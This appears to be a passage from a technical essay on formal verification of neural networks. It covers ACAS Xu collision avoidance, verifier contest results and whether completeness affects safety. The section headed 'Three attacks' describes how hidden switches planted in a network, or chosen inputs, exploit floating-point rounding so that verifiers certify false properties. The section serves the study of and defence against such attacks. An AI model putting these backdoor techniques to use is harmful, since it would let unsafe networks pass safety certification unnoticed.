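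Two of a verifier's three possible answers, "violated" and "unknown", lead to rejection. For a violating design, a complete verifier can at most change an "unknown" to a "violated", and the designer would have rejected that design anyway.

Meng and colleagues make a related point with a table of errors borrowed from statistics. A verifier can accept a good network, catch a violation, miss a violation or raise a false alarm. Soundness rules out missed violations, and completeness rules out false alarms. A false alarm rejects a good network, so eliminating false alarms can't change how many bad networks are accepted.

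Their table has no place for "unknown" because they count an inconclusive result as a rejection. Similarly, *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (2022) says an incomplete verifier may "conservatively suggest a network is unsafe" when it is safe. Kwiatkowska and Zhang write instead that if the computed outputs don't all meet the requirement, "no conclusion can be drawn". Their wording describes the evidence more accurately, since the other descriptions already assume that an inconclusive result means rejection.

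With a time limit, a complete verifier might run out of time splitting cases on a design that a quick bound would have proved, so its accepted set may not contain the incomplete verifier's. Branch and bound mostly avoids this by trying the quick bound before splitting. Both accepted sets lie inside $S$ regardless, so the safety claim still holds, and only the number of good designs accepted could change.

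### One hundred designs

In this invented example, a team has 100 designs, of which 70 satisfy the property and 30 violate it. Its incomplete method can prove the property but never refute it. Its complete method can do both, but a time limit leaves some cases undecided.

| | Incomplete method | Complete method with a time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 40 | 60 |
| Refuted | 0 | 25 |
| Unknown, property true | 30 | 10 |
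| Unknown, property false | 30 | 5 |
| **Violating designs deployed** | 0 | 0 |
| **Good designs lost** | 30 | 10 |

The team deploys 40 designs with the incomplete method and 60 with the complete one, and none of them violates the property. The complete method reduces the number of good designs rejected from 30 to 10. Its proofs are no stronger, because both methods establish the same statement about the same region of inputs.

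The 25 refutations add no safety, because the team would have rejected all 25 designs without them. They do help the team decide what to work on next. With the incomplete method, the team has 60 open cases, half of them impossible to prove, and can't tell which ones deserve another attempt. When the team has a counterexample, it knows to stop trying to prove that design and start repairing it.

### A false property of the two-ReLU network

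The earlier toy network, $y = \operatorname{relu}(x) - \operatorname{relu}(-x)$ with $x$ between $-1$ and 1, shows the same thing with real bounds. It returns its input unchanged, so $y - x$ is 0 everywhere. Now ask for a proof of

$$y - x \le -0.1.$$

The property is false, and every input is a counterexample. Interval arithmetic on the whole region bounds $y - x$ between $-2$ and 2, and the triangle relaxation bounds it between $-0.5$ and 0.5. Both methods return "unknown" because their ranges extend above and below $-0.1$, so neither can prove or disprove the property.

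The complete method splits the region at $x = 0$ and finds that $y - x$ is exactly 0 on each half. It returns "violated" with a counterexample, such as $x = 0.5$. Running the network on any single input would also have refuted the property, so refuting a false property doesn't always require a complete method. The designer rejects the network whichever method is used.

The triangle relaxation also returns "unknown" for the true property $y - x \le 0.3$, since 0.3 also lies between $-0.5$ and 0.5. That range is therefore not enough to tell the true property from the false one. The cut distinguishes them, but it changes the designer's decision only for the true one.

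### What the argument assumes

The set argument is short because it takes several things for granted.

1. Every "holds" is correct. Soundness is a fact about an algorithm, and the program that implements it may fall short. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) mentions earlier work that exploited numerical errors in the optimisation solver inside a verifier. A wrong proof can put a violating design into $A$, whether or not the method is complete on paper.

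2. The designer obeys the rule. If the team in the example deployed everything that its verifier had not refuted, 30 violating designs would enter service with the incomplete method and 5 with the complete one. Completeness would then matter a great deal for safety, and each waiver moves a team some way towards that policy.

3. Rejection leaves nothing worse in service. If a rejected network's place goes to an older system that causes more accidents, losing 30 good designs instead of 10 costs safety as well as money.

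4. The set of designs is fixed. A team with a weak verifier may train smaller networks that are easier to prove things about, and a team with counterexamples may retrain on them. Any design that passes still satisfies the property, so this does not let violating designs in. But the two teams are no longer choosing from the same $D$, and what they deploy may differ in ways that the property doesn't cover.

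5. The property captures what safety needs. The argument shows only that no deployed design violates the property. Suppose 7 of the 70 good designs are dangerous for some reason the property leaves out, and that they turn up in each accepted group at the same rate of one in ten. The team then deploys 4 dangerous designs with the incomplete method and 6 with the complete one. Completeness has put more danger into service, although the share of dangerous designs is unchanged.

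The assumption about the property is hard to meet for ACAS Xu, where researchers have checked what happens when the networks fly the aircraft.

### Flying the ACAS Xu networks

Most properties that researchers have tried to prove about these networks concern a single decision. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) calls such properties *open-loop* and gives the example that the network commands a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Avoiding a collision is *closed-loop*, because the turn changes the positions of the aircraft, and a second later the system has to choose again, perhaps with a different network. A proof about one decision therefore doesn't establish that the whole sequence is safe.

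In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), Clavière, Asselin and colleagues tried to prove the closed-loop property with a sound but incomplete method. For each second of flight, they over-approximated where the aircraft could be and which advisories the network could give there. Where several advisories were possible, they followed each one.

The intruder started on a circle 8,000 ft from the own aircraft, heading inwards. The own aircraft flew at 700 ft/s and the intruder at 600 ft/s. Both were at the same altitude, so only 5 of the 45 networks were needed. Coming within 500 ft counted as a collision. The analysis divided the circle into 629 arcs of 80 ft, and the possible headings on each arc into 316 slices, giving 198,764 cells. If it could not prove a cell safe, it split the cell into eight and tried again, repeating this once more where necessary.

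After about 12 days, they had proved safety for 90.3% of the starting states. The rest, equivalent to some 19,000 cells, remained "unknown". Coverage was about 75% when the intruder came from ahead and to one side, and between 85% and 100% otherwise.

Clavière and colleagues did not find a collision in the unproved part, and their method could not have confirmed one. Some of the unproved states may be harmless. As described, their algorithm reports a proof only if it also shows that the intruder leaves the circle within 20 seconds. An intruder flying almost parallel to the own aircraft might pass at little more than 100 ft/s and still be inside the circle after 20 seconds.

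They suggest switching to a more robust controller whenever an encounter begins in an unproved state. This applies the rejection rule to regions instead of whole designs, and the set argument still holds: a better method could move safe states into the accepted region, but never dangerous ones. However, no general complete method exists because, as they point out, the problem is undecidable when the aircraft's motion follows non-linear equations, as it does in their model.

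Bak and Tran changed the problem so that they could settle it. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the networks, which makes the system behave like a large lookup table. They also treated flight as a series of one-second steps with a constant turn rate, so that the motion in each step is linear. Then they worked backwards from each group of collision states, computing exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and keeping only the positions from which the networks would have given the advisory in question.

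They repeated this one second at a time, working backward. If a chain of earlier positions reaches a separation of more than 60,760 ft, where the system is not yet active, then a legitimate starting point leads to a collision. If every chain ends before reaching that distance, the rounded system is safe. When the search found a collision, they replayed it on the original networks without rounding. If the original networks avoided the collision, they refined the grid and searched again. They proved that this process eventually produces either a safety proof for the rounded system or a real collision in the original one.

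The goal was to prove safety for every speed the networks were meant to handle: 100 to 1,200 ft/s for the own aircraft and 0 to 1,200 ft/s for the intruder, both in level flight and with the altitudes converging. The first grid gave 1,267,200 groups of collision states. The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and aircraft using the original networks also collided.

In one case, the own aircraft was flying at 140 ft/s and the intruder at 1,113 ft/s. The system commanded a right turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the two aircraft still passed within about 310 ft of each other. Checking an open-loop property that requires a turn would not have revealed the problem, because the network did command one. In a worse case, the own aircraft had already cleared the intruder's path when the system turned it back and caused a collision.

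Many of the collisions involved a slow own aircraft, so Bak and Tran tried again with its speed restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. They proved the rounded system safe in that range after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. When they lowered the range to between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, they found a collision in the original system at 964.1 ft/s, with the altitudes converging. The proof therefore covers a very narrow operational design domain, the range of conditions in which an authority approves a component to operate. Even the lowest speed it covers, about 680 miles per hour, is faster than an airliner cruises.

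Restricting the intruder instead did not work. Bak and Tran found a collision with an intruder flying at only 390.1 ft/s, after an encounter lasting 159 seconds. A few seconds before the end, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from $-180$ to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran think the likely cause is this jump in the network's input, which occurred even though the intruder's actual direction had barely changed.

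### Where the two analyses differ

Both analyses assume perfect sensors, a constant speed for each aircraft and an intruder that flies straight. Beyond that they have little in common.

| | Clavière and colleagues | Bak and Tran |
|---|---|---|
| Starting distance | 8,000 ft | More than 60,760 ft |
| Own speed | 700 ft/s | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Intruder speed | 600 ft/s | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Altitude | Equal | Equal or converging |
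| Advisory takes effect | One second later | At once |
| Collision check | Continuous, for 20 seconds | Once a second, for the whole encounter |
| System covered by the proofs | Original networks | Networks with rounded inputs |
| Result | 90.3% of starting states proved safe | Collisions in the full speed range; proof for own speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s |

The results don't contradict each other. None of the collisions described above occurred at 700 and 600 ft/s. The starting conditions also differ. Clavière and colleagues begin with the aircraft 8,000 ft apart and the advisory at "clear of conflict". In Bak and Tran's 140 ft/s case, the system had already been advising turns for more than 45 seconds when the aircraft were that close.

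Fixing the speeds makes a large difference. Bak and Tran also proved the rounded system safe, in about a minute, with the own aircraft at 200 ft/s and the intruder at 185 ft/s. These speeds came from an earlier study of a simpler system, Horizontal CAS (HCAS). *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) likewise credits earlier work with closed-loop proofs for HCAS and its vertical counterpart, VCAS. Such a proof, even if correct, may not cover encounters at other speeds.

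A list of proven properties can fall far short of the whole requirement. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues extended the ACAS Xu benchmark with ten closed-loop scenarios at equal altitude, and two verification tools proved all ten safe. Bak and Tran note that earlier closed-loop proofs of this kind covered only specific scenarios with small sets of starting states, so the system can pass all of them and still have the collisions that Bak and Tran found.

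Bak and Tran check for collisions only once a second, so their safety proof doesn't rule out collisions between checks. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 ft/s each close by 2,400 ft between checks, and the collision zone is only 1,000 ft across, so they could pass through it unnoticed. The collisions that Bak and Tran did find are still valid, because checking more often wouldn't remove them. Bak and Tran say they could extend the method to continuous time by enlarging the sets it starts from.

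Bak and Tran warn that a safe rounded system doesn't imply a safe original one. To get credit for their proof, a designer would have to install the rounding step on the aircraft. Bak and Tran suggest this could make the approach attractive for certification. If the designer installed the original networks instead, the rejection rule would apply, because nobody has proved the property for those networks. The completeness theorem doesn't guarantee such a proof, since it allows the search to end with a proof about the rounded system alone.

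Testing would have been a poor substitute for the proof attempt. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters, each batch as large as the simulation researchers had earlier used to estimate the networks' collision risk. In level flight, each batch contained about 17 collisions. When the altitudes were converging, the average was 0.07, or about seven collisions in 150 million encounters, so a single batch would most likely have contained none. The fastest own aircraft in any simulated level-flight collision was flying at 452.3 ft/s, but the backward search found a level-flight collision at 881.6 ft/s.

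A more realistic flight model would add further ways to fail. Bak and Tran's idealised aircraft turns as soon as it receives an advisory, and they argue that the system should be safe at least under such favourable conditions. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *ACAS Xu Benchmarks*, later proposed closed-loop test problems and published simulation code for both the idealised aircraft and an F-16.

A designer can also try to choose an open-loop property that is strong enough to guarantee closed-loop safety. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) does this for vertical collision avoidance. It builds on Jeannin and colleagues' earlier proof that an aircraft stays safe as long as it takes only certain permitted actions. The verifier then doesn't have to analyse the aircraft's motion together with the network, and the guarantee has no time limit such as Clavière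 and colleagues' 20 seconds. Proving such a property for more networks would mean more networks that avoid collisions, at least for aircraft that move as the earlier proof assumes.

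## When a verifier reports a proof that is wrong

The rejection rule keeps unsafe designs out of service only if the verifier's proofs are correct. Of the hypothetical team's 100 designs, 30 violate the property. Suppose its complete method wrongly reports a proof for one of those 30, while its incomplete method makes no such mistake. Switching to the complete method would then bring 20 more good designs into service, along with one bad one. Completeness could therefore reduce safety if complete tools make this mistake more often than incomplete ones.

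### How rounding breaks a proof

Most proofs about neural networks concern real numbers. Computers run the networks in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of binary digits and rounds after every operation. Single precision (32 bits) can represent every whole number up to $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216. Just above that it skips the odd ones, so $2^{24}+1$ rounds back to $2^{24}$, and the order of a sum starts to matter:

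$$(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24} = 0, \qquad (2^{24} - 2^{24}) + 1 = 1.$$

In double precision (64 bits), both sums are 1. Suppose a network computes this sum in its last layer and the property to be proved is that the output is at least 0.5. A verifier that uses exact fractions will prove it. The proof is correct for the real-number network, but a computer that adds from left to right in single precision outputs 0.

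In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity call a verifier theoretically sound if it is right about the network computed in real numbers, and practically sound if it is right about the network as it runs on particular hardware and software. The order in which numbers are summed can depend on the software library, the processor and how many inputs the computer processes at once. On parallel hardware, the order may change from one run to the next.

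The verifier's own arithmetic can also go wrong. Several complete verifiers pass the problem to a solver for mixed-integer programming, which is linear programming with some variables restricted to whole numbers. A variable that must be 0 or 1 records whether an unstable ReLU is active. The solver uses floating point too, and it treats a constraint as met if the error is below a set tolerance. If rounding makes a case that contains a violation of the property look impossible, the solver discards that case and the verifier reports "holds".

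### Three attacks

Zombori and colleagues exploited solver errors of this kind in 2021. They showed how to add a few neurons to a network as a hidden switch that can replace its normal behaviour with behaviour chosen by the attacker. They targeted MIPVerify, a complete verifier that relies on a mixed-integer solver. When Szász and colleagues repeated the attack on a classifier of handwritten digits, MIPVerify still certified images as robust, meaning that no small change to an image could alter its label, even though the switch could.

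A verifier can report a false proof even when nobody has tampered with the network. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, trained ordinary classifiers on handwritten digits and on small colour photographs. They attacked MIPVerify by choosing the images, without altering the weights. For each image, MIPVerify computes the smallest margin by which the correct label outscores the others anywhere in the permitted region, and it reports "holds" if that margin is above zero.

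Jia and Rinard took an image that MIPVerify had proved robust and darkened it until reducing the brightness factor by another $10^{-7}$ would have made the proof fail. They then used the verifier to find the image in the permitted region closest to being misclassified, and made random pixel changes of at most $2 \times 10^{-7}$ at a time, keeping those that reduced the classification margin. If the running network mislabelled the result, they had a counterexample to a property that MIPVerify had reported as proved.

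Jia and Rinard tried 32 images from each of the two datasets on five ways of computing the network's convolution layers, all available in the PyTorch library. They found a counterexample in 82 of the 320 cases. In 18 of those, the verifier's own image was already mislabelled before any random changes. One fast GPU method, which has larger rounding errors than the others, accounted for 32 of the 82. Because they deliberately picked images at the edge of provability, a quarter is not an error rate to expect in normal use. But the results show that a proof with almost no margin can't be trusted.

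They also ran CROWN, an incomplete verifier, on the digits. It proved 29 of the 32 original images and none of the 32 darkened ones, while MIPVerify reported proofs for all 64. CROWN's bounds were too loose to prove anything so close to the edge of robustness, which kept it from reporting false proofs there.

The protection disappears when the bounds are tight. Jia and Rinard built a small network in which every ReLU is stable, so CROWN has nothing to over-approximate. The last ReLU's input peaks at exactly 0, and the network changes its answer if that ReLU outputs more than $10^{-7}$. CROWN proved that the output never exceeds this threshold, but on all five implementations, rounding pushed it above the threshold for some permitted input.

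Szász and colleagues exploited the difference between the real-number network and the deployed one. They added switches to the digit classifier that depend on the computer's arithmetic, not on the image. One switch computes $\omega + 1 - \omega$, where $\omega$ is so large that adding 1 has no effect at the lower precision, so the result depends on the precision in use. The classifier's accuracy was 98.11% in one precision and 0.11% in the other.

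Three more networks, called Order1, Order2 and Order3, detect the order of addition. Order2 adds 512 copies of $2/512$ and then adds and subtracts $\omega$. From left to right the total is 2, but if $\omega$ comes first, every small term is lost to rounding and the total is 0. Order3 does the same with 512 ones. Order1 is much easier to trigger. With PyTorch on a GPU, its accuracy was 0.11% on one image at a time and 98.11% on batches of ten. Order2 was triggered in one of the eight environments tested and Order3 in none, although an order that would trigger Order3 is allowed.

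They then ran verifiers on the first 100 test images. A tool passed if it refused to certify any of them. All the tools passed on Order1. The other results, with β-CROWN in its 64-bit version, were:

| Verifier | Type | Precision | Order2 | Order3 | Zombori attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | Complete, integer solver | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| RefinePoly | Complete, integer solver | wrong | passed | wrong | wrong |
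| RefineZono | Complete, integer solver | wrong | passed | wrong | solver error |
| MN-BaB | Complete, branch and bound | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| β-CROWN | Complete, branch and bound | wrong | wrong | wrong | passed |
| GCP-CROWN | Complete, branch and bound | wrong | wrong | wrong | passed |
| DeepPoly | Incomplete | wrong | passed | wrong | passed |
| DeepZ | Incomplete | wrong | passed | wrong | passed |

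Szász and colleagues regard the passes on Order2 as lucky accidents, because nothing in those methods guarantees them.

### Wrong answers in the 2026 contest

Most of the mistakes that come to light in the yearly verification contest were not planted. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition, in which 13 tools worked on 3,373 problems in the main track. Under the unchanged scoring rules, a tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and none for an "unknown".

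The organisers imposed 1,135 penalties. Agate, an unfinished newcomer, received 955 of them. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each. The other five tools had none.

These counts can include errors other than false proofs, because the organisers also penalise a tool that reports a violation without a valid counterexample. Agate's developer blames a late bug in the code that writes counterexamples. A similar problem occurred two years earlier, when NeuralSAT and CORA returned results in the wrong format. In *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) planned to score such errors as zero in future.

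For some of the 2026 penalties, the published totals are enough to work out whether the property was true or false. The ACAS Xu benchmark has 139 true properties and 47 false ones. ACT correctly refuted 46 of the false ones and received three penalties, so at least two penalties were for "refuting" true properties. Such errors would lead a designer to reject good components but endanger nobody. NeuralSAT's record on a text-classification benchmark is more worrying. It correctly proved 390 of the 418 true properties and received 86 penalties, so at least 58 penalties were for false properties. The totals don't show which of these were false proofs and which were bad counterexamples.

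False proofs may also go unnoticed, because a tool loses points for a wrong "holds" only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Otherwise the answer earns 10 points like any other proof. SobolBox, which relies on sampling and proves nothing, got credit for 204 "holds" answers and received only two penalties in total. A short list of penalties is therefore weak evidence that a tool is sound. ACT was credited with proving all 200 properties of a benchmark of vision transformers, on which the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. ACT may have a better method for that type of network, but no tool found a counterexample, so the contest results can't show whether its additional proofs are correct.

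The competition has become stricter in how it judges disagreements between tools. In 2021 tools didn't have to supply counterexamples, and *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) counted an answer as wrong if one tool disagreed with all the others, while acknowledging that the one tool might be right. Later editions checked counterexamples but allowed a small tolerance, so a tool that proved a property and a tool that "refuted" it could both be correct under the rules. In 2026 a counterexample's input had to satisfy the specification exactly. If its output missed by up to $10^{-4}$, the tool that supplied it still got its points, but the organisers didn't hold the result against a tool that had reported a proof. They compute the output with a fixed version of one software package, so even this check applies to only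 one environment.

A benchmark with known answers can test a verifier without relying on other tools. SoundnessBench, which the α,β-CROWN team contributed, contains counterexamples planted where the usual gradient-based search has trouble finding them. According to Kaulen and colleagues, every problem in the 2025 edition had a counterexample, so any "holds" answer probably meant a bug, but a tool that never answered "holds" would have avoided suspicion. The 2026 set apparently includes true properties too, since five tools each proved 14 of the 60. On that set, NeuralSAT received eight penalties and α,β-CROWN received one, its only penalty in the main track. Such tests can expose a faulty verifier, but a verifier that passes may still fail on a different kind of network.

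### Does completeness make wrong proofs likelier?

Every tool that gave a wrong proof under the Zombori attack was complete, and both incomplete tools passed. However, β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, which are also complete, passed too. Szász and colleagues explain that the attack works only on tools that use some form of optimisation, and that carefully rounded bound propagation is not vulnerable to it. The risk therefore comes from the solver, and a tool can be complete without one. The current α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks, which brings the risk back for the kind of network an aircraft might carry.

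A better reason to worry about complete methods is that they have little slack to absorb rounding errors, whereas an incomplete method's loose bounds happen to provide it. A complete method can prove properties that hold with almost no margin, and Jia and Rinard constructed counterexamples to such properties. Any method, complete or not, loses some of this slack when it tightens its bounds, and the network that CROWN wrongly verified had none to begin with.

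The attacks on precision and on Order3 fooled every verifier in the table. Completeness made no difference, because all the verifiers were proving properties of a network that differed from the deployed one.

The contest gives little support to the plausible idea that more code means more bugs. SuperSimple is incomplete and deliberately minimal. It searches for a counterexample, computes bounds and stops without splitting, yet it received 14 penalties on the benchmark built from 3-SAT formulas. α,β-CROWN, a far more elaborate tool that uses the same bounding library, solved all 100 of those problems without a penalty. Vibecheck came second overall with no penalties, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. The comparison is rough, since the penalties cover several kinds of error and experienced teams have had years to fix their bugs.

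On this evidence, a designer who moves from an incomplete tool to a complete one takes on some extra risk, mainly from numerical solvers and from properties that are only just true. Requiring a margin would reduce that risk, but Jia and Rinard warn that it is not a guarantee, because a network can magnify a tiny error by any factor. In one of their 82 cases, the attack started from a computed margin of $3.2 \times 10^{-4}$, more than a thousand times the size of each pixel change.

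### Rounding outwards and fixing the arithmetic

A verifier that rounds every bound outwards gives bounds that are correct for the network in real-number arithmetic, but not always for the deployed network. If the verifier evaluates the earlier sum as $(2^{24} - 2^{24}) + 1$, no step needs rounding and its interval is the single value 1. A computer that evaluates the sum as $(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24}$ outputs 0, which is outside that interval. If the verifier also uses this second order, outward rounding gives the interval from 0 to 2, which contains both results.

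Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are safe if the verifier uses the same order of operations and number format as the deployed network. If the order or format is unknown, the bounds are not guaranteed to be safe. Adding the largest numbers first doesn't always produce the lowest result, and they suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard. Jia and Rinard ask that each sound verifier be documented with the implementations its proofs cover. This is more realistic for an aircraft than for a data centre, since the aircraft's maker can commit to a processor and compiled code before asking for approval.

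The maker could also change the network so that rounding errors can be removed. Jia and Rinard suggest making every activation a multiple of some $s_0$ and every weight a multiple of some $s_1$, so that each product and the exact sum of the products are multiples of $s_0 s_1$. If the computer's error is at most $E$ and $s_0 s_1 > 2E$, the exact sum is the multiple nearest to the computed sum, so rounding recovers it regardless of the order of addition. This makes the network coarser, and when they wrote, few people had studied how to train such networks to be robust.

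### Proofs that a second program can check

A verifier has to supply a counterexample when it reports a violation, but it supplies no evidence when it reports "holds". Ladner and colleagues describe proofs of "holds" results as a longer-term goal of the contest.

The two-ReLU network shows what such a proof could look like. Write $a$ and $b$ for the outputs of its ReLUs, so that $y = a - b$, and take the property $y - x \le 0.6$. The triangle relaxation provides $a \le (x+1)/2$, $b \ge 0$ and $b \ge -x$. Add half of each inequality for $b$ to get $b \ge -x/2$. Then

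$$y - x = a - b - x \;\le\; \frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{x}{2} - x = \frac12.$$

The certificate consists of the multipliers, which are 1 for the first inequality and one half for each of the others. Finding good multipliers requires an optimiser, but a short program can check them with a little arithmetic in exact fractions. With branch and bound, the certificate needs a list of multipliers for every case, and the checker must also confirm that the cases cover the whole region. After a million splits, the file could be enormous.

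An independent checker would catch the solver errors that Zombori and colleagues exploited. The multipliers would not add up, so the designer would treat the result as "unknown" and reject the component. Wagner and colleagues investigated a shortcut to tool qualification that relies on the same split between solver and checker. But the certificate still describes the network in real-number arithmetic, and Szász and colleagues stress that even exact verification does not solve their problem unless the deployed network also computes exactly.

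### Checking the verifier's rules

Every bounding method depends on rules such as the triangle inequalities, which their inventors normally prove by hand, and a mistake can be hard to spot. Suppose someone writes the upper line as $uh/(u-l)$, leaving out the constant term. For the two-ReLU network, the verifier would then take the first ReLU's output to be at most $x/2$ and "prove" that $y \le 0.6$, although $y = 1$ at $x = 1$.

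Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, built a tool called ProveSound to find such mistakes. The designer writes the rules in a small special-purpose language, and ProveSound uses a general-purpose logic solver to check whether any input could break them. Because a rule must work for networks of every size and layout, ProveSound checks it on a symbolic fragment that represents every part of a network to which the rule could apply. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) describes a system that uses such checks to develop new rules. When a candidate fails, the solver returns counterexamples, and the system measures how far the rule is from being sound and tries to repair it.

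ProveSound checks the mathematics of a verifier separately from its code. Singh and colleagues explain that the widely used libraries are too large and intricate for existing program verifiers. A program can still implement a correct rule incorrectly, and this check would not detect a bug like the one in Agate's counterexample writer.

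## When rejecting a component, or waiving the rule, costs safety

Even when every proof is correct, following the rejection rule can reduce safety if the rejected component would have been safer than the system that stays in service. Reviewers can also reduce safety by waiving the rule, which means accepting a component although a required property is unproved.

### The system that stays in service

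Let $r_0$ be the probability that an encounter between two aircraft ends in a near-collision with the present system, and let $r_1$ be the same probability with the rejected component. If the rejection was a false alarm, it costs $r_0 - r_1$ per encounter for as long as the present system stays. With $N$ encounters a year and $T$ years until something better arrives, the expected number of extra near-collisions is

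$$N\,T\,(r_0 - r_1).$$

This loss arises only if the designer has no equally good design with a proof. A team that needs one network and has proofs for 40 probably loses little by rejecting 30 other good ones. $r_0$ also depends on what the component would have replaced. If an unmanned aircraft would stay on the ground without the network, $r_0$ is zero, and rejecting the network costs money but does not reduce safety. If airliners would keep flying with an older collision-avoidance system, $r_0$ is the risk with that system.

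Regulators worldwide require the older system, TCAS II, on large commercial aircraft. It uses a large set of hand-written rules to issue instructions to pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu, uses tables of optimised advisories instead. Its airliner version, ACAS Xa, is intended to replace TCAS II.

Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, compared TCAS and ACAS X in millions of simulated encounters. They counted a near-collision whenever the aircraft came within 100 ft vertically and 500 ft horizontally. They then divided the number of near-collisions with each system, including those the system itself caused, by the number with no system. The ratio was 3.60% for TCAS and 1.48% for ACAS X, so keeping TCAS would mean 212 more near-collisions for every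 10,000 that would happen with no system.

TCAS also alerts when it doesn't need to. In recordings from busy American airports, more than 80% of its alerts came during normal operations, and about half came when aircraft were separated vertically by a permitted 500 ft. If two level aircraft approach head-on with that separation, TCAS always alerts, while ACAS X gives no alert. Holland and colleagues report 59% fewer alerts overall with ACAS X in their abstract and summary table, but 50% fewer in the body of their paper.

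Later estimates of the safety gain are smaller. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (2023) cites a 2022 European validation study that found a safety benefit of 16 to 24% when pilots follow the advisories, along with about 60% fewer advisories. The two studies used different encounters and versions of ACAS X, so their results needn't match, but the reduction in alerts looks much better established than the size of $r_0 - r_1$.

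The number of years, $T$, can be large. According to Holland and colleagues, the last revision of TCAS took nearly six years to develop and validate, even though it contained only a few changes.

Whether an aircraft carries ACAS X or the older TCAS could depend on a neural network. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* puts the memory of a recent flight management computer at 512 MB, while the raw ACAS X tables need hundreds of gigabytes. If the only version that fits is a neural network that compresses the tables, and a verifier can't prove a required property of that network, the aircraft keeps TCAS.

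### A network that did better than its table

Nobody has published $r_0$ and $r_1$ for a rejected network and the system it would have replaced. The closest comparison is between the ACAS Xu table and networks trained on it. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) began with one large network of about 600,000 parameters. In 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, the probability of a near-collision was $1.546 \times 10^{-4}$ with the table (about 232 near-collisions) and $1.272 \times 10^{-4}$ with the network (about 191).

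That network took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory, so the developers replaced it with 45 small ones. They also changed the table, which had been marking some encounters as over too early, and retested everything on 10 million encounters.

| System | Near-collisions per 10 million encounters | Encounters in which the advisory reversed direction |
|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 1,472 | 2.70% |
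| First set of 45 networks | 1,846 | 4.75% |
| Second set, trained on smoother scores | 1,564 | 4.35% |
| Third set, trained with run-time adjustments | 1,451 | 3.14% |

The first set of networks had 25% more near-collisions than the table. The developers traced part of the problem to a penalty that made the table's scores jump, which a continuous function approximates poorly. They removed the penalty from the training data and added it back to the network's output. They then found that the collision-avoidance system adjusts the scores during flight, and that their training method had made the networks' choices too rigid for those adjustments to change. They corrected this to produce the third set.

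With the third set, $r_0 - r_1$ is 21 near-collisions in 10 million encounters. If each system had flown its own random sample, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 54. Both systems apparently flew the same encounters, which makes the comparison more precise, but the paper gives no confidence interval. The results support the claim that the third set was about as safe as the table in these simulations, but are weak evidence that it was safer.

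A network can outperform its table because its output varies smoothly between stored entries, while the table uses the nearest entry. In one simulated encounter, the network avoided a near-collision by alerting seven seconds earlier than the table. If the network were required to match the table exactly, that improvement would count as a violation.

### Estimating the risk without a proof

A defender of the rejection rule can reply that a designer without the proof doesn't know $r_1$, and so can't claim that rejection reduced safety. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) argue, as Katz and colleagues did, that simulation can't guarantee correct behaviour in every encounter.

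This is correct about guarantees, but $r_1$ is an average over encounters, and sampling can estimate an average well without any proof about the system's logic. If $n$ independent random encounters produce no near-collision, the 95% upper limit on the probability of a near-collision per encounter is about $3/n$. ACAS Xa had no near-collisions in one million simulated runs in which both aircraft flew straight, so *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* gives an upper limit of three in a million.

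The number's accuracy depends on how realistic the simulated encounters, sensors and pilots are. The same paper tested how much these matter by adding random errors to a simulation of TCAS II and a development version of ACAS Xa. In encounters with both turns and changes in climb rate, near-collisions were 38% less likely with ACAS Xa than with TCAS II if the sensors were perfect. With realistic sensor errors, the advantage fell to 13%.

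Validation studies usually simulate each encounter with perfect altimeters, then add the altimeter error to the final vertical distance between the aircraft. This method misses that a small error in measured altitude often makes a large difference to the outcome, because it can trigger a different series of advisories. In one simulated encounter where only one crew followed the advisories, identical starting trajectories led to a vertical miss of 1,380 ft in one run and 53 ft in another.

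As a result, the usual method often underestimates the risk, and by more for the newer system. In encounters with turns but no changes in climb rate, its estimate was 5% too low for TCAS II and 39% too low for ACAS Xa. The paper suggests that developers may have tuned ACAS Xa against estimates with this bias. This kind of error makes $r_0 - r_1$ look larger than it is, and it could also affect a neural network if its developers keep revising it until the simulation results look good.

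Pilots' responses mattered more than the sensors or the choice of system. When each crew had a 10% chance of ignoring the advisories, between 1.0% and 2.1% of would-be near-collisions still occurred, compared with at most 0.4% when both crews always responded. An airline could therefore reduce $r_0$ without new logic, for example by using the autopilot function, available on some Airbus aircraft, that follows TCAS advisories. That would also reduce the harm from a false alarm.

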